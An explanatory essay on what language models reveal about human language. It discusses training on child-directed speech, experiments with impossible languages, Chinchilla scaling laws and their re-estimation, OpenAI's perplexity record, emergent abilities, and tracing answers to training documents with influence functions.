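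The transformers that Ahuja and colleagues trained to form questions first learned the wrong rule, the linear one. The researchers saved copies of each network during training and removed some of the attention heads, the components that let a transformer draw on earlier words. After 15,000 training steps, one network chose the correct auxiliary in 30% of the new questions. Removing some heads raised this to 100%, and removing others lowered it to 0%, the score the linear rule predicts. The network had learned both rules, and they coexisted for most of training while the hierarchical one gradually took over. Children seem never to go through a stage of using the linear rule, or at least Crain and Nakayama saw no sign of one in children as young as three. When Ahuja and colleagues added 10,000 examples that fitted only the hierarchical rule, they could no longer find a part of the network that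 followed the linear rule. But those examples made up about 9% of the training data, many times their share in speech to children.

Models and children share some difficulties. Yang and colleagues found that their transformers had more trouble with questions containing "the man who the boy saw" than with those containing "the man who saw the boy", and children also master the first kind of clause later. In the 2025 BabyLM models, scores on minimal pairs rose steadily with training, but the ability to form past tenses of invented verbs didn't improve for the first 10 to 50 million words. English-speaking children of three or four have heard about that many words and already say *goed* and *runned*, so they have a rule for the past tense and apply it too widely.

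Language models also learn words in a different order from children. In 2022 Tyler Chang and Benjamin Bergen tracked when surprisal dropped for more than 600 early-learned words as several models trained, and compared this with the ages at which children learn the words. How often a word occurs mattered far more for the models than for children. Children learn words for concrete things early, but concreteness did not help the models in the same way. Chang and Bergen took this as a sign of how much children gain from handling objects and talking with people. Yang and colleagues note that blind children learn language normally, so sight can't be essential, but blind children can still handle objects while people name them.

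Simpler input may help at the start of training. *Tree Transformers are an Ineffective Model of Syntactic Constituency* (2024) cites a finding by Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen that models learn hierarchical rules more readily if their training begins with speech to children. When Yang and colleagues compared their child-oriented text with the same amount of Wikipedia, transformers trained on the child-oriented text did much better on *wanna*, probably because Wikipedia hardly ever uses the word, but worse on question formation at every size. The most popular approach among BabyLM competitors in 2025 was to arrange the training material in a helpful order, often from easy to hard, but the entries that did best changed the network's design or its training objective instead.

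## Training on languages no human speaks

Researchers use experiments with restricted training text to test whether models can learn the rules that people learn. They can also test whether models have trouble with rules that people never learn. Linguists call an invented language impossible if they think no human could acquire it as a native language. A language that put *not* after the third word of every sentence would be impossible in this sense, because no known language has grammatical rules that count words.

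In 2023 Chomsky and two co-authors wrote in the *New York Times* that ChatGPT and similar programs are "incapable of distinguishing the possible from the impossible". If a model learns impossible languages as easily as real ones, its success with English is poor evidence that it resembles an English speaker, because a model that could learn any language would also learn English. People who think humans have a special capacity for language must also accept that there are languages humans can't readily learn. Tim Hunter, a linguist at the University of California, Los Angeles, told Quanta Magazine (2025) that if humans are hardwired to learn certain things, they must also be "hardwired not to learn other things". If a network with no built-in grammar had trouble with the same languages as people do, linguists would have less need for an innate grammar to explain why nobody speaks those languages.

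### How to make an impossible language

In *Mission*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) made impossible languages by applying a rule to every sentence of a large English text. GPT-2's tokenizer, the program they used to split text into word-pieces, divides "He cleans his very messy bookshelf." into nine pieces, three of which (*books*, *he* and *lf*) make up *bookshelf*. In the last two rows of the table, the marker S replaces the ending of a singular verb.

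| Language | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English | No change | He cleans his very messy books he lf . |
| Random shuffle | A new random order for each sentence | messy books his he very . lf He cleans |
| Shuffle by length | One fixed order for all sentences of nine pieces, another for ten, and so on | He messy . lf his very books cleans he |
| Local shuffle | The same reordering of every three pieces | his He cleans books very messy . he lf |
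| Even–odd shuffle | Every other piece first, then the rest | He his messy he . cleans very books lf |
| Partial reversal | Reverse everything after a randomly placed R | He cleans his very messy books R . lf he |
| Full reversal | Insert R, then reverse everything | . lf he R books messy very his cleans He |
| Marker, no counting | S right after the verb | He clean S his very messy books he lf . |
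| Marker, counting | S four words after the verb | He clean his very messy books he lf S . |

Each group has a control close to English. The control is English itself for the shuffles, English with R inserted for the reversals, and the version with S right after the verb for the counting language.

The researchers train a separate network from scratch on each language. At intervals, they measure its perplexity (lower means better prediction) on held-out sentences altered by the same rule. Plotting perplexity against training steps gives a learning curve. If the control's curve stays below the altered language's, the control was easier for the networks to learn.

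Most of these rules are reversible, which makes the comparison fairer than it looks. If a rule f turns each sentence s into one altered sentence f(s), and never turns two sentences into the same one, then P(f(s)) = P(s). A perfect predictor would have the same total surprisal on both languages, so any gap between the curves must come from the learner. The random shuffle is an exception because it can add up to log₂(9!), or about 18.5 bits, of surprisal to a sentence of nine pieces. No learner could avoid this extra surprisal, which is up to roughly two bits per piece.

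### Results for English

Kallini and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design five times for each language, using the BabyLM collection of about 100 million words. In every group the control had the lowest perplexity. The random shuffle was hardest, followed by the shuffles by length and then the local shuffles, which were easier with smaller windows. The reversed languages were much closer to their control in perplexity, and the counting languages were closer still.

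Perplexity averages over the whole text, and the marker is only a small part of it, so the team also measured the surprisal of the marker itself. Surprisal was lowest when the marker came right after the verb, higher when the network had to count four word-pieces, and higher still when it had to count four words. The networks learned to predict the marker in the right place in all three languages, but less strongly when they had to count.

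To find out how the networks did this, the team took internal states from a network reading a sentence with a plural subject and put them into the same network as it read the singular version. In all three languages, the swap changed the predicted marker when made at the subject in the early layers, or at the last word before the marker in later layers. The networks therefore seem to have moved information about the subject to that last word in much the same way, whether or not the rule involved counting. The network that didn't have to count learned to do this sooner, after about 1,500 training steps.

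Kallini and colleagues think the bias responsible involves information locality, the tendency for words that help to predict each other to be close together. They suggest that networks acquire this bias from learning to predict the next word, and that people have it because they process speech as it arrives. The even–odd shuffle moves *He* and *cleans*, which were neighbours, five places apart. Larger shuffling windows can also separate words further. Full reversal leaves all the distances unchanged, which would explain why it is nearly as easy as English, but not why it was slightly harder than partial reversal.

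A preference for short distances plausibly explains most of these results. A learner with that preference but no bias against counting would still have more trouble with a marker four words from its verb than with a closer one.

### Twelve languages, then nine

Yang, Aoyama and colleagues (2025), in *Anything Goes?*, extended the test to 12 languages from four families. They used translations of the same set of about a million sentences, roughly 10 million words in English, and trained the same GPT-2 design three times on each version. In 11 of the languages, the real language had a lower average perplexity than every altered version at every point they measured. The exception was Italian, where swapping each pair of neighbouring word-pieces gave a slightly lower perplexity than the original order, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.353). Some of the real languages'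 advantages also faded later in training, especially in French, Italian and Portuguese.

The results were less clear when all the languages were pooled. Real Arabic, Russian and Turkish had higher perplexities than English shuffled in windows of three, although, as far as anyone knows, children don't find Arabic harder to acquire than the shuffled English. A classifier trained to separate real from impossible languages by their perplexities reached an F1 score of 0.75. A perfect classifier would score 1, and one that called every language impossible would score less than 0.5. This is a harsh test, though, because perplexity also depends on how a tokenizer splits each language.

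The team also tried rearranging only the noun phrases, in English, Chinese, Italian and Portuguese. Languages differ in how they order phrases like "the three interesting books", but no known language uses "books three the interesting". Imposing any single order lowered perplexity, even an order that no language uses. Yang and colleagues point out that real languages allow exceptions such as "a beautiful five days", and forcing these into one pattern makes the text more predictable. (The rule is no longer reversible, so the argument about perfect predictors doesn't apply.)

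They therefore added a second test using pairs of sentences, one in the natural order and one rearranged. They took the proportion of pairs in which a model trained on natural text favoured the natural order, and subtracted the proportion in which a model trained on rearranged text favoured the rearranged one. The difference was positive in all four languages for the two orders that no language uses, which suggests the natural order was easier to generalise. But in English and Chinese it was also positive for orders that real languages use, so part of the effect may come from the rearranging itself.

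A third study found no such preference. Ziv, Lan and Chemla (2025), in *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally*, trained the GPT-2 design on nine languages and six altered versions of each. They compared learning curves by the average difference

(1/N) × Σ (Bᵢ − Mᵢ)

where Bᵢ is the real language's perplexity at the i-th of N measurements and Mᵢ is the altered language's. A negative number means that the real language was easier. This happened in 28 of 54 comparisons, when tossing a coin would give 27 on average (p = 0.892). Most of the curves almost coincided. Perplexity also varied more from one real language to another than it did between a language and its altered versions.

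The three studies differ in several ways that could explain the conflict:

| | English study | Twelve-language study | Nine-language study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training text | BabyLM, about 100 million words | Translated sentences, about 10 million words in English | Wikipedia, 90 million words or symbols per language |
| Units | Word-pieces | Word-pieces (characters for Chinese) | Whole words |
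| Runs per version | 5 | 3 | Apparently 1 |
| Warm-up (starting with small adjustments) | 300 steps | 120 steps | None |

The tokenizer seems the most likely cause. When a model works with word-pieces, shuffling separates the pieces of a word, so *lf* no longer follows *books* and *he*. The pieces of a word predict each other well, so some of the difficulty in the first two studies may come from broken words rather than from grammar. With whole words as units, shuffling leaves each word intact. The number of runs also matters. Ziv and colleagues report about 81 hours of computing at roughly an hour per run, enough for one run on each of their 81 datasets. Their count also treats a tiny difference the same as a large one, so chance variation between runs could easily reverse many of the comparisons.

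Ziv and colleagues admit that such choices could reverse the results, but argue, fairly, that a method for explaining which languages exist shouldn't be so sensitive to them. However, one result held across all the changes. Swapping neighbouring units made learning harder in 11 of Yang and colleagues' 12 languages and in 8 of Ziv and colleagues' 9, and Kallini and colleagues found the same in English with windows of three. We would expect this from locality, because swapping turns ABCD into BADC, which moves B and C from neighbours to three places apart.

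### Larger models and older networks

All three studies used a small model design from 2019. In *Scaling Makes It Possible*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained much larger models on altered English and found that most of the gaps shrank. The table shows how much higher each altered language's perplexity was than its control's, as a percentage.

| Alteration | GPT-2, 0.1 billion parameters | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
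|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random shuffle | 83.9 | 88.2 | 33.6 | 39.3 |
| Shuffle by length | 58.3 | 39.3 | 21.8 | 17.0 |
| Partial reversal | 9.9 | 7.6 | 5.5 | 2.9 |
| Marker four words after the verb | 32.9 | 14.5 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that larger models rely more on meaning and less on word order, which lets them master any language whose meaning is recoverable. They see this as support for Chomsky's side. But the smallest Qwen model has half as many parameters as the Llama model and much smaller gaps, so size can't be the main reason they differ. The Llama and Qwen models had also been trained on trillions of word-pieces before this training began. A fluent English speaker could probably get used to a displaced verb ending quickly too, but that wouldn't show that children could acquire the rule natively. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train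 large networks from scratch on the altered text.

The design of the network may also matter. Wang and Ma (2026), in *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition*, compared GPT-2, a transformer, with LSTMs, an older recurrent design, on English, reversed English, and a version that placed *not* according to whether the number of words was odd or even. GPT-2 learned ordinary English more easily in most conditions, while the LSTMs showed little difference. This is weak evidence because the researchers ran each condition only once, but it agrees with a 2020 study by Jeff Mitchell and Jeffrey Bowers, whose recurrent networks learned subject-verb agreement accurately even in reversed text. If the difference holds up, the preference for real languages comes from something in the transformer, not just from learning to predict text. Locality couldn't explain a large gap for reversed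 sentences, since reversal keeps neighbouring words together.

### Are these the right impossible languages?

Bowers and Mitchell (2025) argue in *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* that the languages that were hard for the models to learn are just more complex or more random. Randomly shuffled words have no order to learn, and Bolhuis and colleagues deny that they form a language. Giving each sentence length its own shuffled word order effectively creates a different language for each length, so it would be surprising if the result were as easy to learn as English. A network that processes text from left to right also has no access to the sentence's length at the first word, so it can't determine which order applies.

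Bowers and Mitchell add that some languages were bound to be hard for language models to learn, because the "no free lunch" theorems show that a learner that does well on some kinds of data must do badly on others. They consider the impossible languages that models learn easily to be stronger evidence, and conclude that these falsify the models as accounts of how people learn.

Critics are right that the random and length-based shuffles reveal little about grammar. But swapping neighbours follows one short rule for sentences of every length, and it still usually made the language harder for models to learn. The theorems also don't determine *which* languages a learner will find hard, so it would still be informative if a network and a child had trouble with the same ones.

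Futrell and Mahowald, who co-wrote the English study and reported it as evidence of human-like biases, reply that Bowers and Mitchell misdescribe it, because every altered version was harder to learn than its control. They say that a soft bias can slow the learning of some languages without ruling any out, and that a model doesn't have to fail on impossible languages to teach linguists something. The difference in difficulty is enough to answer Chomsky's claim that models learn possible and impossible languages "with equal facility", at least for the models tested, but a slight preference is only slight evidence that a model learns as people do.

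Hunter (2025) makes a more damaging criticism in *Kallini et al. (2024) Do Not Compare Impossible Languages with Constituency-based Ones*. Linguists claim that when one word depends on another at a distance, the rule refers to phrases and not to the number of words in between. The counting language in the English study puts the marker four words away from its verb, but the control puts it right next to the verb. The two languages share the rest of English grammar, including agreement with the subject, but they differ in distance as well as in counting, and either difference could have made the counting language harder.

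Hunter suggests comparing two languages that both move the marker away from the verb. One counts four words, and the other puts the marker at the end of the verb's object. These invented sentences follow the two rules:

| Counting words | Using phrases |
|---|---|
| She paint the fence every summer S | She paint the fence S every summer |
| He read it to his young S daughter | He read it S to his young daughter |
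| She want the old house by S the river | She want the old house by the river S |

People should find the right-hand rule more natural, although the marker's distance from the verb varies. Hunter didn't run the experiment. He warns that deciding where an object ends can be controversial, as in "look up the number".

In *Language models as tools for investigating the distinction between possible and impossible*, Kallini and Potts (2025) welcome these pairs as new test cases. They propose a cycle in which researchers train models on possible and impossible languages, study the biases behind the results, and then redesign the models to separate the two kinds better. For example, transformers have nearly perfect memory for earlier words, so restricting it might strengthen their preference for locality. Researchers would also have to state what each feature of the model corresponds to in people.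 But if they adjust a model until its results match linguists' judgments about certain languages, that match is no longer independent evidence. They would need to set some languages aside for testing, as they do with held-out text.

### Probabilities in trained models

In *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025) asked instead whether the probabilities of models already trained on ordinary text reveal which sentences are grammatical. They compared endings for sentences like "John was craving a glass of cold water". *Cold beer* is less common, *cold tears* is odd, *cold laptops* makes no sense, and *water cold* is ungrammatical. They tested eight models on 50 sentences of each kind. All eight gave the ungrammatical sentences higher surprisal (lower probability) than the ordinary ones. But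 seven gave the odd sentences about the same surprisal as the ungrammatical ones, and all eight gave the nonsensical sentences higher surprisal than the ungrammatical ones.

So high surprisal isn't enough to identify a grammatical error, as Hu and colleagues' theory of probability and grammar would predict. Nobody is likely to want to say that John craved a glass of cold laptops, even though the sentence is grammatical. The results don't undermine comparisons that hold the message constant, and they have little bearing on impossible languages. Putting an adjective after its noun is a mistake in English but normal in Italian, so a child could learn a language that did it.

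Leivada and colleagues also question whether shuffled languages should be hard for models. In people, the preference for locality comes from limited memory, which models don't share. They suggest that models do badly on shuffled text because it differs from their training data. That could be true of a model trained on ordinary English, but Kallini and colleagues trained each network only on the altered language it was tested on.

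### People learning unnatural rules

The main evidence on how people handle such languages comes from an experiment led by Mariacristina Musso and reported in *Broca's Area and the Language Instinct* (Moro, 2003). German speakers learned some real rules of Italian or Japanese, and some invented rules that used the same words but broke the principles that linguists think all languages follow. Activity in Broca's area, a region long associated with grammar, increased over time only as they learned the real rules.

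Futrell and Mahowald point out that the participants learned the unnatural version of Italian about as accurately and quickly as the real one. If so, comparing learning curves would have failed to separate possible from impossible languages in people too. But adults learning a few rules in a laboratory might treat them as puzzles, which is different from acquiring a native language. Hunter allows for this, and says what matters is whether a learner handles rules based on phrases better than rules based on counting. Nobody can run the direct test because, as Kallini and Potts say, exposing children only to an impossible language would be deeply unethical.

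The brain result suggests looking inside the networks as well as measuring how fast they learn. Kallini and colleagues did this by swapping internal states, and found much the same process whether or not the network had to count. That looks more like a difference from people than a similarity, but each network they compared was trained on only one language. A closer parallel to Musso's experiment would be to teach one trained network both kinds of rule and see whether it used different parts for each.

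### An experiment that could decide the matter

The most useful next experiment would repeat Hunter's comparison with the other differences removed. Researchers would train networks from scratch on two versions of the same text, one with the marker four words after the verb and one with it at the end of the object, choosing sentences so that the average distance from verb to marker was the same in both. They would use both whole words and word-pieces, several human languages, networks of several sizes, and at least five runs of each version. They would then measure the surprisal of the marker, including after objects longer than any in the training text.

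If the networks learned the phrase-based rule more easily with both tokenizers, they would share the preference that linguists attribute to people. It would be wrong to say that they learn possible and impossible languages equally well, even in the case that matters most to generative linguistics. If they learned the counting rule just as easily, Bowers and Mitchell's conclusion would be much harder to reject. If the result depended on the tokenizer, learning curves would be a poor guide to which languages a network learns most naturally. Teaching adults small versions of the same two languages would show whether people's learning curves differ in the way researchers expect the models' curves to differ.

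## How performance grows with data

Part of Norvig's proposal for understanding a model with billions of parameters was to study how well it learns from different amounts of data. Companies do this for a practical reason. A large training run is very expensive, and they want to know how good the model will be before paying to train it.

### A formula for the loss

A scaling law is a fitted formula relating a model's prediction error to its size and its amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 transformers, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and fitted this one:

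L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, the model's average surprisal per word-piece, using natural logarithms instead of base 2. Dividing it by 0.693 gives bits, and e^L is the perplexity.
- N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of word-pieces in the training text.
- E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is above zero because nobody can know for certain how a writer will continue.
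- A/N^a is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training it for a limited time on a limited sample of text.
- A, B, a and b are constants estimated from the training runs, as is E. The exponents a and b determine how quickly the two terms shrink.

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. The same team also trained a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion word-pieces of text. For a model of that size, the formula gives

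L = 1.69 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.28 ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

which is a perplexity of about 6.9. Doubling the text multiplies the last term by 2^(−0.28), or about 0.82, and reduces it from 0.163 to 0.134. The perplexity falls to about 6.7. The next doubling multiplies the term by 0.82 again, so each doubling lowers the loss by less than the one before, and halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text.

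The formula helps in deciding how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size and training text. Training computation is roughly proportional to N × D, so a bigger model has to be trained on less text. An earlier scaling law, from 2020, implied that most of any increase in computation should go into bigger models. Hoffmann and colleagues found that size and data should grow about equally, which meant that the large models of the time were too big for the amount of text they had been trained on. They tested this with Chinchilla, which had a quarter of the parameters of an existing model, Gopher, and about four times the training text, for the same computation. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher in all 19 categories of one large collection and scored 67.6% on a broad set of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

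This was a real prediction, since the budget was nearly 200 times the largest in the team's fixed-budget experiments. But the comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a better method for adjusting its parameters.

The researchers built a network that nobody can interpret, as Breiman's second culture would, and then described it with a five-constant curve of the kind his first culture prefers. The curve is easy to understand, but it describes only the total error. Two models with the same loss could have learned different things, and the formula has no terms for words, phrases or grammar. Hoffmann and colleagues found almost the same balance between model size and data when they trained on computer code. A generative linguist could fairly argue that a curve that fits both code and English reveals little about English.

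Norvig used Newton's G as an example of a trained parameter. Physicists can use the same G for any two masses, but the constants in a scaling law depend on the text, the tokenizer and the design of the network.

### Different constants, similar fit

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 data points from a published chart, working out each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Their estimates were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The two sets of constants have different implications for a model of Chinchilla's size:

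| | Published constants | Re-estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor (E) | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Total loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Fall in loss from doubling the data | 0.029 | 0.017 |

The totals are close, but the gain from doubling the text is only about 60% as large under the re-estimate. Some of the difference comes from rounding b from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published paper. The rest comes from a mistake in the original fitting. The team averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up, which made the fitting program stop too early. The mistake also explains why the published uncertainty intervals were so narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that intervals that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

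The re-estimate supports Chinchilla's practical advice of about 20 word-pieces of text per parameter, whereas the published constants implied about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) derives a best ratio proportional to C^((a − b)/(a + b)), where C is computation. With the re-estimated exponents, a thousandfold increase in C would lower the ratio by only about 16%.

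Long-range forecasts are much less reliable. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for different sets of constants that fit the same training runs almost equally well. On synthetic data, two fits within 1% of the best possible one differed by a factor of 75 in how much computation they predicted it would take to reach a certain loss. On four real collections of training runs, the predictions differed by factors of 14 to 146 among fits at least as good as the one the standard procedure returned. Mlodozeniec and Frei call this the Rashomon effect, a term they take from Breiman. The formula has only five constants, but it has the same problem as Breiman's 32 neural networks. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) also reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the gap between the small runs and the large one grows.

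### OpenAI's loss since 2022

Until recently, outsiders could apply these formulas only to models whose developers had published the details. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's own record. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most techniques in modern AI draw on an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. He therefore proposes perplexity as a common measure of progress. This is very close to the notion of success that Chomsky had complained about, which was approximating unanalysed data.

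The record covers 13 models, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that these losses are averages of natural logarithms. A loss of 0.99 is therefore a perplexity of 2.7, and a loss of 0.76 is a perplexity of 2.1. Between those two losses, the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gave to the next piece of code rose from 37% to 47%.

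Nobody could have worked out from those two percentages that one model would make up references and the other would help settle open problems. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said of the chart that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the record of OpenAI's pretraining loss. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, which is 7.1 times as fast. Under a scaling law with fixed constants, we would expect the loss to fall more slowly over time, since each doubling of size and data helps less than the last. So either OpenAI's inputs grew much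 faster than before or its methods improved, which would change the constants.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, offers a mundane explanation for the recent acceleration, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years and then got those years' improvements all at once. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might result from how OpenAI measured it, and the company admits that its held-out sample is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o, which could distort comparisons with older models, but that change came well before 2026 and so can't explain the acceleration.

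For the dispute between Norvig and Chomsky, the flat part of the curve may matter more than the steep part. According to *Don't Worry About the Vase*, the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later models were far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that three of its four measures of capability began to improve faster around the time reasoning models appeared.

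Loss therefore isn't a complete measure of what a system can do, as Pachocki acknowledges. Kaplan (2026), his counterpart at Anthropic, agrees, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. In 2026 loss and capability diverged in the other direction, when loss broke its trend but two capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports a hypothesis from METR's researchers that models may differ in how well they use extra output.

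*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of the gap between a model's perplexity and its capability. A model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z, but if it gave Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite.

Chomsky's description fits today's systems less well than it fitted those of 2011. Their developers still begin by approximating unanalysed data, but they then reward the models for getting answers right. The systems can now succeed at more than prediction, though this doesn't make them explanations of anything.

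It is also unclear how much of the improvement in prediction came from better models. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined each year's published training methods from 2019 to 2025 with each year's public text collections. At the largest scale they tried, which was still small, better text made training 12.0 times as efficient and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They had to score the models on fairly easy question-answering tests, which made the results noisy. Still, during these years, much of the "something" that Norvig said was working right seems to have been the selection of text.

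### Smooth loss and sudden gains

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that are missing in small models and present in larger ones. They said that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extending the curve for small models. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on a set of simple arithmetic problems until they had about 13 billion parameters, when their scores rose sharply, although the loss showed no such jump.

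One reason is that the loss is an average over an enormous number of predictions, and hardly any of them involve arithmetic. If a model suddenly learned to add, the average would barely move. Eric Michaud and colleagues turned this into a theory in 2023. Suppose that a model learns separate skills one at a time, starting with the most useful, and that the k-th skill matters for a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(1 + α). After n skills, the remaining loss is proportional to

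Σ 1/k^(1 + α), summed over all k > n ≈ 1/(αn^α)

This is a power law, like the terms in the scaling law. With α = 1, the sum is about 0.095 after ten skills and 0.00995 after a hundred. The curve looks smooth even though the model learns each skill abruptly. In Suzuki and Sugawara's terms, this is a how-possibly explanation, since real skills may not come in separate units.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of the jumps come from the scoring. A sum is usually marked right only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets a five-digit answer right with probability p⁵:

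| Chance of getting each digit right | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of getting all five right | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.59 |

The top row rises steadily, while the bottom row stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for nearly correct answers to arithmetic problems, the jumps mostly turned into gradual improvements. With more test questions, they also found that the small models did slightly better than chance. In a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the apparent jumps occurred under two scoring rules, an exact match with the right answer and a multiple-choice grade. They also produced "emergent" abilities in vision networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

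This explains many jumps well, but the jumps still matter, because someone who needs a sum needs every digit to be right. There is also evidence that some jumps remain under scores that give partial credit. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues trained models of three sizes and compared them by loss instead of by size. On several exams and sets of mathematics problems, models of all three sizes stayed at chance until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the multiple-choice exams, the same was true of scores that gave credit for the probability a model put on the right answer.

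Chance may also make performance appear to jump. In 2025 Rosie Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers many times on invented tasks, changing only the random starting point. At a given size, some models learned the task and others failed almost completely. The proportion that succeeded changed gradually as size increased, but a researcher who trained only one model at each size could easily have seen a sudden jump.

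Someone following Norvig's advice therefore needs to measure several things. The loss shows whether a model is learning, but not what it is learning. An all-or-nothing score shows whether the model can do a task, but does not measure any improvement before it succeeds.

### How often a model has met a fact

Researchers can also study how a model's knowledge of a particular thing depends on how often that thing appeared in the training text. They need a model whose training text is public, which excludes most commercial models.

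In 2022 Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues gave arithmetic problems to GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and counted how often each number occurred in its training text. The model was better at multiplying common numbers. Its accuracy was more than 20 percentage points higher for problems with 24 than for problems with 23, which is rarer. In some tests, accuracy was over 70 points higher for the most common tenth of numbers than for the least common tenth. A program that multiplied by a general rule would do equally well with common and rare numbers. Current models solve such problems easily, so the result doesn't apply to them, but it shows how a decent average score can hide knowledge that depends heavily on particular examples.

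Nikhil Kandpal and colleagues counted how many training documents mentioned both the subject of a trivia question and its answer. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of questions with about ten such documents and more than 55% of those with about 10,000. Famous facts might be easier for other reasons, so to test whether the documents caused the difference, the team retrained a smaller model without some of them. Its accuracy on the corresponding questions fell.

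People, like language models, know famous facts better than obscure ones, but models seem to need more repetition. People can sometimes learn a fact after hearing it only once. In 2024 Hoyeon Chang and colleagues took partly trained copies of OLMo, a model whose training text is public, and added invented facts to the rest of its training. Each exposure made a fact slightly more probable, but the model then gradually forgot it. If a fact appeared too rarely, the model forgot it before the next exposure.

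How often facts appear in the training data also affects how a model represents them. In 2025, Jack Merullo and colleagues examined relations such as the one between a country and its capital. In some cases, a single simple transformation of the network's internal numbers takes it from any country to the right capital. They found that this simple form appeared consistently in the seven-billion-parameter version of OLMo once the pairs in a relation had occurred together about 1,000 times on average, and in GPT-J after about 2,000 times, regardless of when in training the pairs had occurred. This kind of result supports Norvig's approach because it links a fact about the data to a fact about the inside of the network, and a researcher can check it on another model.

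### Tracing an answer to its training documents

Counting only works if the researcher already knows what to count. Suppose a model solves an equation correctly, and someone wants to know which documents taught it to. The surest method is to remove one document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely, but this takes a full training run for every document. An influence function estimates the result without retraining. It works as follows:

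1. Take the question and the model's answer, and calculate the gradient of the answer's loss, written ∇L(q). This is a list with one number for each parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would affect the loss.
2. Calculate the same kind of list for a training document, ∇L(z). It shows which way that document pushed the parameters during training.
3. Allow for the rest of the training text. If changing a parameter would spoil many other predictions, the document can't have moved it far. A table called the Hessian, H, records how sharply the overall loss rises as the parameters move, and its inverse converts a push into an estimated movement.
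4. Multiply the three together: influence = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z). A positive result means that giving the document more weight would make the answer more likely.
5. Repeat this for every document in the sample, and rank them.

A made-up model with two parameters shows why the third step matters. Suppose the answer's gradient is (2, 1) and two documents have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). Taking the dot product of each document's gradient with the answer's gives scores of 4 and 2. But if the overall loss rises four times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, the influences are 4/4 = 1 and 2/1 = 2, which reverses the ranking. For a model with seven billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

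In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. In larger models, the most influential documents were related to the answer by theme more than by wording. Surprisingly, if a document mentioned the key phrases in the opposite order from the question and answer, its influence fell almost to zero. A person who reads that George Washington was the first US president can also say who the first president was, so this looks like a difference in how people and these models learn.

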